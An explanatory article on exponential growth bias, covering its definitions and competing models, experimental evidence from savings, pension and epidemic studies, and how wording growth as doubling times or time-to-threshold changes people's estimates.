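# Exponential growth bias and communicating trends rather than current levels

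## What is exponential growth bias?

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate where exponential growth leads, usually by treating it as closer to linear than it is. A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage in every period, so the amount added keeps rising. Savings grow this way at a fixed rate of interest. Bacteria in a fresh culture and infections early in an epidemic also do so for a time. Psychologists have studied the bias since the 1970s, and their experiments show that it is common. It drew more attention during the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials had to explain why a small number of cases could be an emergency. Climate change and progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are similarly hard to explain, because describing how things stand today can leave a very different impression from describing how fast they are changing.

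### Linear and exponential growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period. In *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, the law professors Teichman and Zamir (2022) give the example of an author who writes five pages a day, so the manuscript grows from 5 pages to 10, 15 and 20. Their example of exponential growth is a culture of microorganisms in which every cell splits in two at regular intervals. Each round of splitting adds as many cells as the culture already holds, which produces the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32.

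Many quantities grow neither linearly nor exponentially. The square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 rise by more at every step, but the percentage increase falls from 300% to 125% to 78% to 56%, so the series is not exponential. Exponential growth can also be slow. A deposit that earns 2% a year grows exponentially and takes 35 years to double. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) list the belief that exponential growth is always very fast among the popular misconceptions about it. They call this belief potentially dangerous because people who hold it may fail to recognise an exponential process in its slow early stage.

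The growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in one period. If N₀ is the starting value, r the growth rate written as a decimal (so that 9% is 0.09) and t the number of periods, then

N(t) = N₀(1 + r)^t

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by 1 + r each period. Linear growth from a starting value N₀ follows N₀(1 + rt), adding rN₀ each period. Banks call exponential growth compound interest and linear growth simple interest.

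The doubling time is how long a quantity growing at a constant rate takes to double. It is the value of t at which (1 + r)^t equals 2, and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

At a constant growth rate, the time a quantity takes to double doesn't depend on its starting value. The mathematician Johnson (2024) points out in *Logarithms* that an epidemic therefore grows from 100 to 200 infections in roughly the time it takes to grow from 100,000 to 200,000.

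The rule of 70 gives the approximate doubling time without a calculator by dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent. It works because ln(1 + r) is close to r when r is small, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 2% per period, the rule gives 35 periods, which is almost exact. It somewhat underestimates the doubling time when growth is fast, giving 7.8 periods instead of 8.0 at 9%, and 2.7 instead of 3.0 at 26%. Schonger and Sele recommend dividing 72 instead, which is more accurate for rates around 8% and easier to do mentally.

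### A worked example

Suppose a country has 1,000 cases of an infectious disease and the number doubles every 3 days. In 30 days it doubles ten times, which multiplies it by 2^10, or 1,024. On day 30 the country has 1,024,000 cases.

Suppose a resident sees the count go from 1,000 to 2,000 in the first 3 days and expects another 1,000 cases every 3 days after that. Ten of these increases add 10,000, so the resident expects 11,000 cases on day 30, an estimate that is too low by a factor of about 93.

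The mistake is hard to notice at the time because exponential and linear growth can look alike at first. If cases double every three days, the counts on days 0, 3, 6 and 9 are 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. If they instead rise by 1,000 every three days, the counts are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. The two series match on the first two dates and differ by only 1,000 cases on the third, a gap that delays in testing and reporting could easily hide in a real outbreak. The resemblance lasts longer when growth is slower. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 7% per period reaches 107, 114.5 and 122.5, while one that gains 7 per period reaches 107, 114 and 121. After fifty periods, they reach about 2,946 and 450. This happens because (1 + r)^t and 1 + rt are nearly equal while r times t is small, but the gap between them grows without limit as t increases. An early level is therefore compatible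 with very different futures, and even a short run of early values may not distinguish between them.

People make the same mistake when they estimate how long growth will take. Someone who adds 1,000 cases every 3 days would expect the country to take 3,069 days, more than eight years, to reach 1,024,000 cases. If cases double every 3 days, it takes 30 days. Underestimating exponential growth therefore means guessing too small a number for a given date, or expecting growth to reach a given number later than it does.

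### How researchers define the bias

Economists and psychologists agree on the direction of the error but describe it slightly differently. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define it as a "tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, describe it as a partial neglect of compounding. A person with the bias can therefore allow for some of the growth on growth and still greatly underestimate the total.

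Levy and Tasoff express this with a weighted average of the two formulas above. If b(t) is what a person believes the quantity will be,

b(t) = αN₀(1 + r)^t + (1 − α)N₀(1 + rt)

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the belief is accurate, and at α = 0 the person thinks growth is linear. In the example of the 1,000 cases, counting in 3-day periods, a person with α = 0.5 would expect 517,500 cases on day 30.

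Stango and Zinman's model shrinks the exponent instead, so that b(t) = N₀(1 + r)^(βt), with β between 0 and 1. A person with β = 0.5 answers as though only five of the ten doublings will happen and expects 32,000 cases. Both people are "halfway" to an accurate belief according to their respective models, yet the first person's estimate is out by a factor of 2 and the second's by a factor of 32, so a figure for someone's bias means little unless we know which formula it comes from. Schonger and Sele stress that these are "as-if" models, meant to predict the answers people give and not to describe the thinking that produces them.

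These definitions are harder to apply outside a laboratory because exponential growth in the real world ends. Johnson notes that an epidemic runs out of people to infect. Teichman and Zamir write that in a closed system, growth that begins exponentially often ends up following an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top. They add that researchers often dispute whether a given process is exponential at all. A forecaster who gives a figure below N₀(1 + r)^t may therefore have made no error and simply expect the growth rate to fall. A low guess is a clear case of the bias when the question specifies a constant growth rate, as many experiments do. When nobody knows how long the growth rate will hold, a low forecast alone isn't enough to tell whether the forecaster misjudged the arithmetic or had a considered view about the future.

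### Level and trend

The level of a quantity is its value at one date, as in "The country has 1,000 cases." The trend is how the quantity changes over time. A communicator can give the trend as a growth rate, a doubling time ("Cases are doubling every 3 days") or a series of dated values.

The current level and the trend can't substitute for each other. If one country has 1,000 cases, doubling every 3 days, and another has 50,000, doubling every 30 days, anyone comparing levels on day 0 would worry about the second. By day 19 the first has overtaken it, and on day 30 the first has 1,024,000 cases and the second has 100,000. But the trend alone is just as incomplete, because a doubling from 5 cases to 10 burdens hospitals far less in the coming week than a doubling from 50,000 to 100,000.

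During the pandemic, British health officials published both a growth rate and an R value for infections. The UK Health Security Agency's *The R value and growth rate* (2022) describes the growth rate as approximately the percentage change in the number of infections each day. R, the better-known figure, is the number of people one infected person infects on average. An R above 1 means that the epidemic is growing, but R alone does not show how quickly, since one disease might take days to pass from person to person and another might take years. The agency told readers to consider both figures alongside the number of people currently infected, noting that an R of 1 with 100,000 people infected is a different situation from an R of 1 with 1,000.

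Trends are also harder to measure than levels. In its last bulletin, in December 2022, the UK Health Security Agency put the growth rate for England between 0% and 4% a day. Infections would double in about 18 days at 4% and stay flat at 0%. The estimates described transmission two to three weeks earlier, because infections take time to show up in hospital data. That delay matters little when infections are flat, but in the example of the 1,000 cases, the count multiplies by 32 in 15 days.

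### Frames and logarithmic axes

A frame is one of several ways of stating the same facts. "Cases grow by 26% a day", "cases double every 3 days" and "cases grow tenfold every 10 days" are three frames for one process, apart from small rounding differences. A communicator can also present either the number of cases in 30 days or the number of days until cases reach a million. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, compared frames of both kinds, using a scenario almost identical to the worked example, and found that wording changes the size of the error. Wording would have no effect if people did the arithmetic, because the frames are mathematically equivalent.

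Graphs involve a similar choice, between a linear and a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so each gridline might mark another 100,000 cases. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so each gridline might mark another doubling or another factor of ten. For example, two graphs of the 1,000-case example could both be 10 centimetres tall and end at 1,024,000 cases. The linear axis would start at zero. The logarithmic axis can't, because no number of halvings reaches zero, so it would start at 1,000 and give each doubling one centimetre.

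| Day | Cases | Height on linear axis | Height on logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.02 cm | 1 cm |
| 9 | 8,000 | 0.08 cm | 3 cm |
| 15 | 32,000 | 0.31 cm | 5 cm |
| 21 | 128,000 | 1.25 cm | 7 cm |
| 27 | 512,000 | 5 cm | 9 cm |
| 30 | 1,024,000 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

On the linear axis, the curve stays near the bottom of the graph for two weeks and then climbs half its height in the last 3 days. On the logarithmic axis, it is a straight line. Any population that changes by a constant factor produces a straight line on a logarithmic axis, as the University of Maryland's *Why does log-transformation unbend the plot of exponential growth?* (2007) explains, and the slope depends on the factor. A steady trend is therefore easy to see, and so is a change in it, because the line bends when the growth rate rises or falls. However, large differences in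 level look smaller on a logarithmic axis. The last centimetre of the graph represents 512,000 cases and the first represents 1,000.

### Why the bias matters for public decisions

Many public decisions depend on a threshold, a value at which something important happens, such as hospitals filling up. Suppose that in the worked example hospitals fill at 512,000 cases, on day 27, and that restrictions take 9 days to slow the disease. The government then has to act by day 18, when there are 64,000 cases, an eighth of the number that would fill the hospitals. That looks premature to anyone who judges by the current level. Teichman and Zamir argue that the bias explains why governments respond late to new threats of this kind, including COVID-19. The official inquiry into the British response reached a compatible finding about timing. Its chair, Baroness Hallett, concluded in *Module 2 Report*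 (2025) that the lockdown might have been shorter, and conceivably unnecessary, if the restrictions of 16 March 2020 had come earlier, when there were fewer cases. She attributed the delay to several causes, including misleading assurances that the country was ready for a pandemic and an inadequate system for testing and tracing, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to the bias.

The definitions fit epidemics best, since infections are countable and early growth is often close to exponential. They fit climate change more loosely. The level might be the warming to date and the trend the warming per decade, but Teichman and Zamir claim only that some of the processes behind climate change are nonlinear, with feedbacks that speed up the change in temperature. In AI, the level is what present systems can do and the trend is how quickly that is improving. Even what to count is open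 to argument in AI, because a capability has no natural unit like a case of disease or a degree of temperature.

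## How large is the error, and who makes it?

The error ranges from negligible to enormous, depending mainly on how fast and how long the quantity grows. Members of the public are almost exactly right when they estimate five years of savings at 5% interest. But when a quantity nearly triples every year, most people's guesses for a few years ahead are less than a tenth of the correct figure.

### Extrapolating a series of numbers

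Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias, *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, in 1975. They showed people several years' values of a fast-growing pollution index and asked them to predict its value some years later. According to Teichman and Zamir, 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct value, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

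*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. Most people extrapolate such a series as though the exponent were much smaller, typically about a fifth of its true size when they see numbers and a twenty-fifth when they see a graph. With a fifth of the exponent, growth falls from 172% a year to 22%, and the prediction for 1980 is about 400. That is less than the 613 they would reach by adding the last increase, 93, in each of the next five years.

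Wagenaar and Timmers also looked for ways to present exponential growth that an ordinary person could follow. In 1978 they reported that longer series made no difference (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*). In 1979 they replaced the numbers with duckweed spreading over a pond. McGowan, Lunn and Robertson (2019), in *Underestimation of money growth and pensions*, note that people in those experiments still underestimated fast growth, including trained professionals and students who had learned about the bias beforehand.

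People made better predictions when the series fell. Many rising quantities can also be expressed as falling ones. Population growth, for example, means fewer square miles per person, and inflation means fewer litres of petrol per dollar. The index above becomes 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403 when reversed, and the best prediction for 1980 is 3. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Utrecht students 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each and instructions to rely on intuition. Among those who predicted the 1980 value, the typical student took account of more than half of the exponent, and the best quarter were about right. The improvement may owe more to the task than to a better grasp of growth. A falling series has already done most of its falling by the time people see it, and a guess between 403 and zero can be off by at most 400.

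### Savings, loans and pensions

Growth rates in household finance are much lower, but the periods are long. Stango and Zinman used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that described a loan with monthly repayments over a year and asked people for the interest rate. About 98% gave a rate that was too low. People with larger errors also had more short-term debt relative to income, saved less and had lower net worth. This is weak evidence about compounding in particular, because it comes from a single question, with no payment for accuracy, and people may have answered with whatever rate they thought was normal for a loan.

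Levy and Tasoff introduced a better measure of the bias in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*. They invited 990 members of a nationally representative American panel to take part online, and 569 did. A typical question described one asset worth $100 that grows by 10% each period and another that doesn't grow, and asked how much the second would have to be worth for the two to be equal after 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, and a person who ignores compounding says $300. Participants answered ten such questions and earned 80 cents for each answer within 10% of the truth, and less for rougher answers. They had a week and could have used a calculator or asked a friend.

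Exactly correct answers were more common than any particular size of error, presumably because participants worked out many answers with a calculator. But on questions where the bias would lead people to answer too low, the median answer was about 30% too low. Of the 561 participants whose answers the researchers could analyse, 184 (about a third) answered as though compounding did not exist, and only 23 got every question right.

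In the Irish experiments, the error grew with the number of years. McGowan and colleagues asked 77 members of the public, recruited for a television programme about personal finance, what €1,000 would be worth at 5% a year. After five years the correct answer is €1,276, and the median answer was 98% of it, which is what linear growth would give. At 20 years the median answer fell to 84% of the correct €2,653. Linear growth would give €2,000, or 75%, so the median participant had allowed for some compounding, although McGowan and colleagues equate the answer with linear growth.

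The same people did far worse when the question was about paying in €1,000 every year, as most pension savers do in some form. After 40 years the fund would hold €126,840. The median answer was about €43,000, or 34% of that, and a quarter of the answers were below €25,000, even though the contributions alone come to €40,000. Levy and Tasoff found the same problem in their American sample, where a third of the answers about regular saving were below the sum of the contributions. Some of what looks like exponential growth bias in pension questions is therefore a failure to add up the contributions. But most participants in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) also expected 40 years of savings to grow linearly, so misunderstanding compounding is still a large part of the problem.

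### Two models of the error

Wagenaar and Sagaria's model shrinks the exponent. Apart from a second parameter that scales the estimate up or down, it is the formula that Stango and Zinman later adopted, in which $1 at rate i appears to grow to (1 + i)^(βT) after T periods. Levy and Tasoff's model replaces this with

perceived value of $1 = (1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

The formula describes a saver who imagines that a fraction α of the interest stays in the account and earns more interest, while the rest earns nothing. Take $100 at 10% for 30 years. With α = 1, the second term disappears and the saver correctly expects $1,745. With α = 0, the first term stays at $100 and the second adds $10 a year, so the saver expects $400. With α = 0.5, the first term is $100 × 1.05^30, or $432, and the second adds $150 of simple interest, for a total of $582.

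A person with α = 0.5, halfway between the two extremes, gives a dollar answer much nearer the linear one, because α lowers both the rate at which money compounds and the share of interest that compounds. A plain weighted average of exponential and linear growth, which is a looser version of the model, would give $1,072. The gap between the two formulas is larger when growth is fast. In the epidemic that starts with 1,000 cases and doubles every 3 days, Levy and Tasoff's formula gives an estimate of about 62,700 cases on day 30 for a person with α = 0.5, roughly an eighth of the weighted average.

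The older model makes several wrong predictions. One is that people underestimate growth even after one period, before any interest compounds. With β = 0.5, a person would expect $100 at 4% to become about $102 after one period. Levy and Tasoff asked this question, and three-quarters of their sample correctly answered $104. In the newer formula, the value after one period is 1 + i for any α.

A model that shrinks the exponent also cannot reproduce linear growth. For $100 growing at 10% a year, β has to be about 0.48 to give the linear answer of $400 after 30 years, but the same β gives $159 after ten years, when a person who ignores compounding would say $200. This is a serious fault because a third of the people in the population being modeled ignore compounding entirely.

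The models differ most on shrinking quantities. In an example from the 2012 working-paper version of *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, an asset that loses 10% a year is worth about 59% of its original value after five years. A person who subtracts 10% of the original value each year would answer 50%, which is too low, as Levy and Tasoff's model predicts. The older model, with β = 0.5, predicts an answer of 77%, which is too high. When Levy and Tasoff asked about negative interest rates, twice as many people guessed too low as too high, which favours their model. Their model also explains a mistake about fluctuating rates. If an investment earns 60% in every odd year and nothing in every even year, many people take the ordinary average of 30% a year, but the equivalent constant rate is 26.5%.

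α alone doesn't give the size of anyone's error, which also depends on the rate and the horizon. At 5% for 20 periods, a person with α = 0.9 is only about 5% too low, and even a person who ignores compounding is only 25% too low. On a loan that charges 1% a day, the person with α = 0.9 underestimates the debt after a year by about 30%. The one who ignores compounding expects to owe less than five times the original sum and in fact owes nearly 38 times.

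### Who makes it

General education seems to make little difference. In the American sample, α was unrelated to education, age, race, sex or the ability to work out a single period of interest, a basic test of numeracy. But Levy and Tasoff caution that their measure of α is noisy, which would hide a modest link with education. They also cite a 2012 study by Almenberg and Gerdes that used a broader test of financial literacy and found more bias among people with low scores.

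Advanced study of mathematics doesn't reliably protect against the bias either, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a 2022 protocol for a systematic review. Familiarity with compounding seems to matter more. McGowan and colleagues asked 39 people at an Irish conference on economics and psychology, nearly all of them academic researchers, what €1,000 would be worth after 30 years at 5%. They allowed 30 seconds and no calculators. The correct answer is €4,322 and the median answer was €4,500, but the answers varied widely. A quarter were at or below about €2,500, the linear answer, and another quarter were above roughly €17,000. The respondents knew that they had to adjust for compounding but had only a vague idea by how much.

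Eisenstein and Hoch (2007), as cited by McGowan and colleagues, found that experts often use the rule of 72 to estimate doubling times, and that teaching it to novices increased the share of correct answers. In the later Irish experiments, practice with a pension calculator also reduced the error, but only partly, and mainly among better-educated people who had no pension.

The amounts that experimenters pay don't remove the bias. Neither of Levy and Tasoff's experiments compared paid with unpaid groups, so they don't show how much incentives help. The 6% of the American sample who reported using an online calculator did very well, with a median α of 0.96 against 0.56 for everyone else, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

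People don't seek out help, even though it is so effective. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) tested whether people know that they need it. They gave 96 students at the Claremont Colleges in California 32 questions about growing assets, without calculators or phones. Students earned up to $25 for accuracy on one question picked at random, and an answer that was off by 50% earned nothing. Before giving their final answers, they stated how much they would pay for the correct answer or for a spreadsheet for each question.

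Students who answered without help earned $11.33 on average. The correct answer would have earned them the full $25, or $13.67 more, but the average student offered only $5.70 for it. By this measure, 86% were overconfident, and the least accurate students tended to be the most overconfident. If anything, the instructions would have encouraged higher bids, because students had to work through an example in which the right bid was $15.50.

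Students offered an average of $4.59 for a spreadsheet, but those who received one did not do significantly better. A spreadsheet multiplies correctly only after its user has set up the problem. The paper concludes that the market won't correct the bias, because the people who most need advice are the least willing to pay for it. The sample was small and came from one group of colleges, and choices made for small laboratory stakes may not predict how people choose a mortgage. Still, the finding helps explain how the bias can persist when free compound-interest calculators are widely available.

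### Why people guess too low

Some people misjudge exponential growth because they treat it as linear. On the simplest questions in Levy and Tasoff's American sample, a third of all answers were exactly what linear growth would give, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Linear thinking can't fully explain the error, because many people give answers between the linear estimate and the true value. McGowan and colleagues describe the 1975 participants as starting from a linear estimate and adjusting it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Timmers and Wagenaar point to a related effect found by Tversky and Kahneman, whose participants came much closer to the product of the numbers from 1 to 8 when the sequence began with 8 × 7 × 6 than when it began with 1 × 2 × 3. People seem to base their estimates on the first few steps. This is consistent with their success at estimating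 falling series, which begin with their largest numbers.

The public's estimates of exponential growth mostly fall below the true value. If people understood growth and only struggled with the multiplication, their errors should fall on both sides, as the Irish academics' did. Wagenaar's group also found that when people extrapolated year by year, they applied the same multiplier at every step, and it was too small. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* concluded that people use "the correct rule but the wrong parameters", so the error comes from how they read the growth rate off the series, not from the later arithmetic.

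In *Perception of inflation*, Jones (1984) disputed even that much. He reanalysed another researcher's data and argued that people perceive exponential growth as a polynomial, a curve like x² or x³ that steepens but eventually falls behind any exponential. Timmers and Wagenaar had already objected to an earlier version of this idea. They argued that any polynomial fitted to a falling series like theirs falls too fast. For example, a straight line through the last two values of their index, 1,097 and 403, drops below zero within a year. Their students, however, tended to expect the index to fall too slowly.

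This seems to contradict the experiment with negative interest rates, where people expected too steep a fall, but the tasks were different. Levy and Tasoff stated the rate, and a person told "minus 10%" can easily subtract 10 five times. Timmers and Wagenaar showed people a series and left them to work out the rate. Probably no single mechanism explains both results. People who know the growth rate probably tend to neglect compounding, while people who see only the data tend to misjudge the rate.

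### How much of the early evidence survives

Hamann (2022) argues in *On getting it right by being wrong* that a seminal and increasingly cited study of how laypeople extrapolate exponential growth is seriously flawed. He adds that the case shows how readily experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics themselves.

Even without the experiments from the 1970s, there is evidence of the bias from the American sample, the Irish public and the Claremont students. Goda and colleagues (2015), a team that included Levy and Tasoff, also found that about a third of people in a representative American sample ignored compounding completely. During the pandemic, the 122 people in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* also gave answers that were far too low when they extrapolated epidemic curves that had a defined correct answer. Participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential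 coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* underestimated the growth in COVID-19 cases over five days in March 2020 by 46%.

The direction of the error is better established than the exact figures from the 1970s. At ordinary interest rates, most later studies found that people were off by a modest percentage rather than a factor of ten. Very large errors reappear when growth is fast, as in Schonger and Sele's infectious-disease experiments. They also found that fewer people guess too low when given a doubling time. It is therefore reasonable to believe that people can be wrong by a factor of ten or more about fast growth, but quoting "90% of people" as a fact about people in general would be unwise.

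### When a low answer is a mistake

The Irish savings question gave the rate, the period and an assurance that there were "no fees, charges or tricks", so a low answer is an error. A low answer to Levy and Tasoff's questions about assets is also an error.

This is less clearly true of the series tasks. Timmers and Wagenaar asked people to predict on the condition that nothing would stop the trend, but left them to decide what the trend was. The index 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 fits an exponential curve very well. It also fits a fourth-degree polynomial perfectly, as any five points would, and that curve reaches 4,353 in 1980. Someone could therefore answer 4,353 without making an arithmetical mistake and still be more than 80% below the official answer. The exponential is a much more natural choice for anyone who notices the constant ratio, so the researchers had good reason to treat it as correct.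 But the low answers in these tasks combine a failure to recognise the pattern with a failure to continue it.

A real forecast is even less certain. Epidemiologists have found that even the early phase of an outbreak may grow slightly more slowly than exponentially. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* simulates outbreaks in which new cases are proportional to C^p, where C is the number of cases so far and p is between 0.9 and 0.96. Growth would be exponential if p were 1. If an outbreak starts with one case and has a growth parameter of 0.4 per day, as in those simulations, p = 1 gives about 7 cases after 5 days and 22,026 after 25, while p = 0.9 gives about 6 and 1,024.

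A forecaster who saw only the first five days and predicted 1,000 cases on day 25 would be too low by a factor of 22 in the first outbreak and almost exactly right in the second. Scoring against constant growth would put this forecaster with the two-thirds of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants who gave less than a tenth of the correct answer.

To distinguish bias from a considered expectation that growth will slow, a researcher can ask forecasters what growth rate they expect in each period, compound those rates from the current level, and compare the result with the level they predicted. If the two figures agree, there is no sign of exponential growth bias, even if the forecast later proves wrong. If a forecaster expects cases to keep doubling at a steady rate but predicts far fewer than those doublings would produce, the forecaster has compounded the growth incorrectly.

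## Which wording makes growth easier to judge?

Rewording the same facts can shrink the error considerably. People judge fast growth better when they hear a doubling time instead of a growth rate, and when they estimate how long a quantity will take to reach a given number instead of how large it will be on a given date. Most of the evidence for this comes from one online experiment that Schonger and Sele ran on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland's schools, universities and non-essential shops were closed because of the pandemic.

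### Four versions of the same epidemic

The 459 participants were students at Swiss universities in fields outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Without countermeasures, cases would grow by 26% a day, doubling every 3 days. Hand-washing, social distancing and similar measures would slow growth to 9% a day, or a doubling every 8 days.

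Schonger and Sele randomly assigned each student to one of four groups, each with a different frame. Two groups saw growth rates and two saw doubling times. In each pair, one group estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and the other estimated the time until the country had 1 million cases. Every student answered three questions, about fast growth, slow growth and the benefit of slowing the disease. The researchers asked them not to use calculators and paid everyone 10 Swiss francs regardless of accuracy.

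An answer counted as biased if it gave too few cases or too many days. On the question about slowing the disease, an answer counted as biased if it gave too few cases avoided or too few days gained.

| What students estimated | Correct answer | Median, growth rate | Biased, growth rate | Median, doubling time | Biased, doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% | 256,000 | 67% |
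| Days to 1 million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 42% | 30 | 21% |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% | 15,000 | 41% |
| Days to 1 million cases, slow growth | about 80 | 90 | 54% | 80 | 28% |
| Cases avoided in 30 days | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 94% | 82,000 | 87% |
| Days gained before 1 million cases | about 50 | 60 | 44% | 50 | 36% |

Students did worst when they saw a growth rate and estimated cases. Their median guess was 15,000, only 1.5% of the true figure. Someone who ignored compounding would add 26% of 974, about 253 cases, every day and reach 8,571 on day 30, so the typical student allowed for some compounding. But a disease that goes from 974 cases to 15,000 in 30 days grows by about 9.5% a day, so the median student answered the question about fast growth almost as though it were the one about slow growth.

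### Why doubling times are easier

If cases grow by 26% a day, the number on day 30 is 974 × 1.26^30, which hardly anyone can work out mentally. When the same growth is described as one doubling every 3 days, a student can divide 30 by 3 to get ten doublings, then double 974 ten times. A student who remembers that 2^10 is about 1,000 can just multiply 974 by 1,000.

People can still make mistakes, because each missed doubling halves the answer. The median guess of 256,000 is exactly eight doublings of 1,000. Some students may well have understood the problem, rounded 974 up to 1,000 and lost count of the doublings.

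Doubling times also helped with slow growth, but the numbers used in the question made the benefit look larger than it was. Thirty days contain 3.75 eight-day doublings. A student who rounds this up to four gets 15,584 cases, which is above the correct answer of 13,105 and close to the median guess of 15,000. Rounding down to three gives 7,792, so whether a student counted as biased could depend on which way they rounded.

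### Why it is easier to estimate time

If d is the doubling time, N₀ the starting number and N the target, then

time to reach N = d × log₂(N / N₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from N₀ to N. Going from 974 to 1 million takes almost exactly 10 doublings, so the answer is 3 × 10 = 30 days for fast growth and 8 × 10 = 80 days for slow growth. The time is proportional to the number of doublings, whereas the number of cases grows exponentially with that number. Under fast growth, a student who counts eight doublings instead of ten answers 24 days instead of 30. If the student is estimating cases, the same mistake makes the answer too low by about 750,000.

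Part of the improvement might come from the change of units, since an error that looks enormous in cases can look small in days. Stango and Zinman's model, which shrinks the exponent, allows a rough check. The median guess of 15,000 cases corresponds to β = 0.39. A person with that β would expect the country to take 76 days to reach 1 million cases, but the median student who estimated time from a growth rate said 30. With doubling times, the model predicts an answer of 37 days, and the median student again said 30. The typical student therefore did better when estimating time than the change of units alone would explain.

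It is less clear that students given growth rates understood the problem better. They had no easy way to calculate a time from 26% or 9%, and their median answers were 30, 90 and 60 days. These look like guesses of one, three and two months, and one month happened to be correct for fast growth. Students given doubling times had median answers of 30, 80 and 50 days, all correct. Their median for slow growth was 80 days and only 28% answered higher, so at least a fifth must have answered exactly 80, an unlikely guess.

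The share of biased answers is also an imperfect way to compare estimates given in cases with estimates given in days. It gives an answer of 900,000 cases the same weight as one of 9,000, and it ignores errors in the other direction. People who lose count of the doublings will underestimate the number of cases, which counts as bias, but they will also underestimate the time, which doesn't. Some of the fall from 67% to 21% could come from this.

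For slow growth, asking students to estimate time instead of cases reduced the share of biased answers by only 11 percentage points with growth rates and 13 with doubling times, compared with 48 and 46 for fast growth. The two slow-growth tasks were not directly comparable, because students who estimated cases had to project growth over 30 days (3.75 doublings), while those who estimated time had to follow it for 80 days (ten doublings).

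### The benefit of slowing an epidemic

The question about countermeasures is the closest to a real decision, because governments choose between faster and slower growth. The measures in the scenario would prevent almost all of the million cases, since slow growth leads to only about 13,000. The median student estimated that they would prevent 8,600 cases when given growth rates (too low by a factor of about 115) and 82,000 when given doubling times (too low by a factor of about 12). But the share of students who guessed too low was only 7 percentage points lower with doubling times, a difference that could be due to chance.

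Misjudging the two growth rates explains only part of this error. If a student's answers were consistent, the benefit they gave would equal their estimate for fast growth minus their estimate for slow growth. Among those who saw the benefit question first, 66% of the growth-rate group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave a benefit smaller than this difference.

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele measured how far students' stated benefits fell short of the benefits their own estimates implied. For every 100 avoided cases implied, students who saw the benefit question first reported about 37 with growth rates and 14 with doubling times. Those who had already estimated the two outcomes reported 69 with growth rates and 81 with doubling times. The analysis left out anyone whose stated benefit exceeded their estimate for fast growth. Such answers make no sense, but excluding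 them removes errors in only one direction and probably makes the gap look larger. Even so, it seems sensible for a communicator to give both outcomes, a million cases without the measures and 13,000 with them, before discussing the benefit.

Time gained was much easier to estimate. If each of ten doublings takes 5 days longer, the gain is 50 days, which was the median answer among students given doubling times. Schonger and Sele write that this frame "fully eliminates" the bias. That is true of the median student, but 36% of the group still underestimated the benefit.

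### Knowing about the bias

Near the end of the experiment, the students saw the fast-growth question again and judged how most other participants had answered it. Of those who had estimated cases, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought others had guessed too low. They were right, but most had made the same mistake. Because 90% of the growth-rate group guessed too low, at least 73% of that group must have both made the error and expected it of others.

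Schonger and Sele conclude that awareness of the bias doesn't prevent it. The answers about time suggest that this awareness was also rather shallow. In both groups that estimated time, 66% of students believed that most others had given too long a period, but only 42% in one group and 21% in the other had. Perhaps they expected this error because news coverage of the pandemic had taught them that people underestimate exponential growth. People can't work out from this general belief how much to adjust a particular estimate, or whether to adjust it at all.

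In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) asked 76 German business students to make estimates without calculators and judge their own accuracy. The students had studied compound interest the year before and could earn up to €15 for an accurate estimate. On average, they thought they had a 37% chance of being within 10% of the correct answer, but only 8% of their answers were that close. When they estimated future values, the median answer was 54% too low.

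### How far the result can guide communicators

*Intuition and exponential growth* reports the same medians and percentages as the 2020 paper because it reanalyses the same data, from the 227 students who estimated cases. Citing the two papers as separate studies therefore counts one experiment twice. No one appears to have independently replicated the comparison between all four frames. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated a different experiment, in which people estimated growth in steps.

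The sample was also narrow. The typical student in the reanalysis was a woman in her twenties studying law, medicine or architecture who rated her mathematical ability as average. Nobody earned more for a better answer, although the results from the German business students suggest that paying for accuracy would not have removed the error.

A more serious limitation is that the numbers made doubling times easy to use. Thirty days is exactly ten 3-day doublings, and 1 million is almost exactly ten doublings from 974. Real doubling times are rarely so convenient. If cases doubled every 4.3 days and hospitals filled up at 600,000 cases, a reader would have to work out that this takes a little over nine doublings, then multiply by 4.3 to get the number of days. Doubling times would probably still be easier than growth rates, but the advantage might be smaller.

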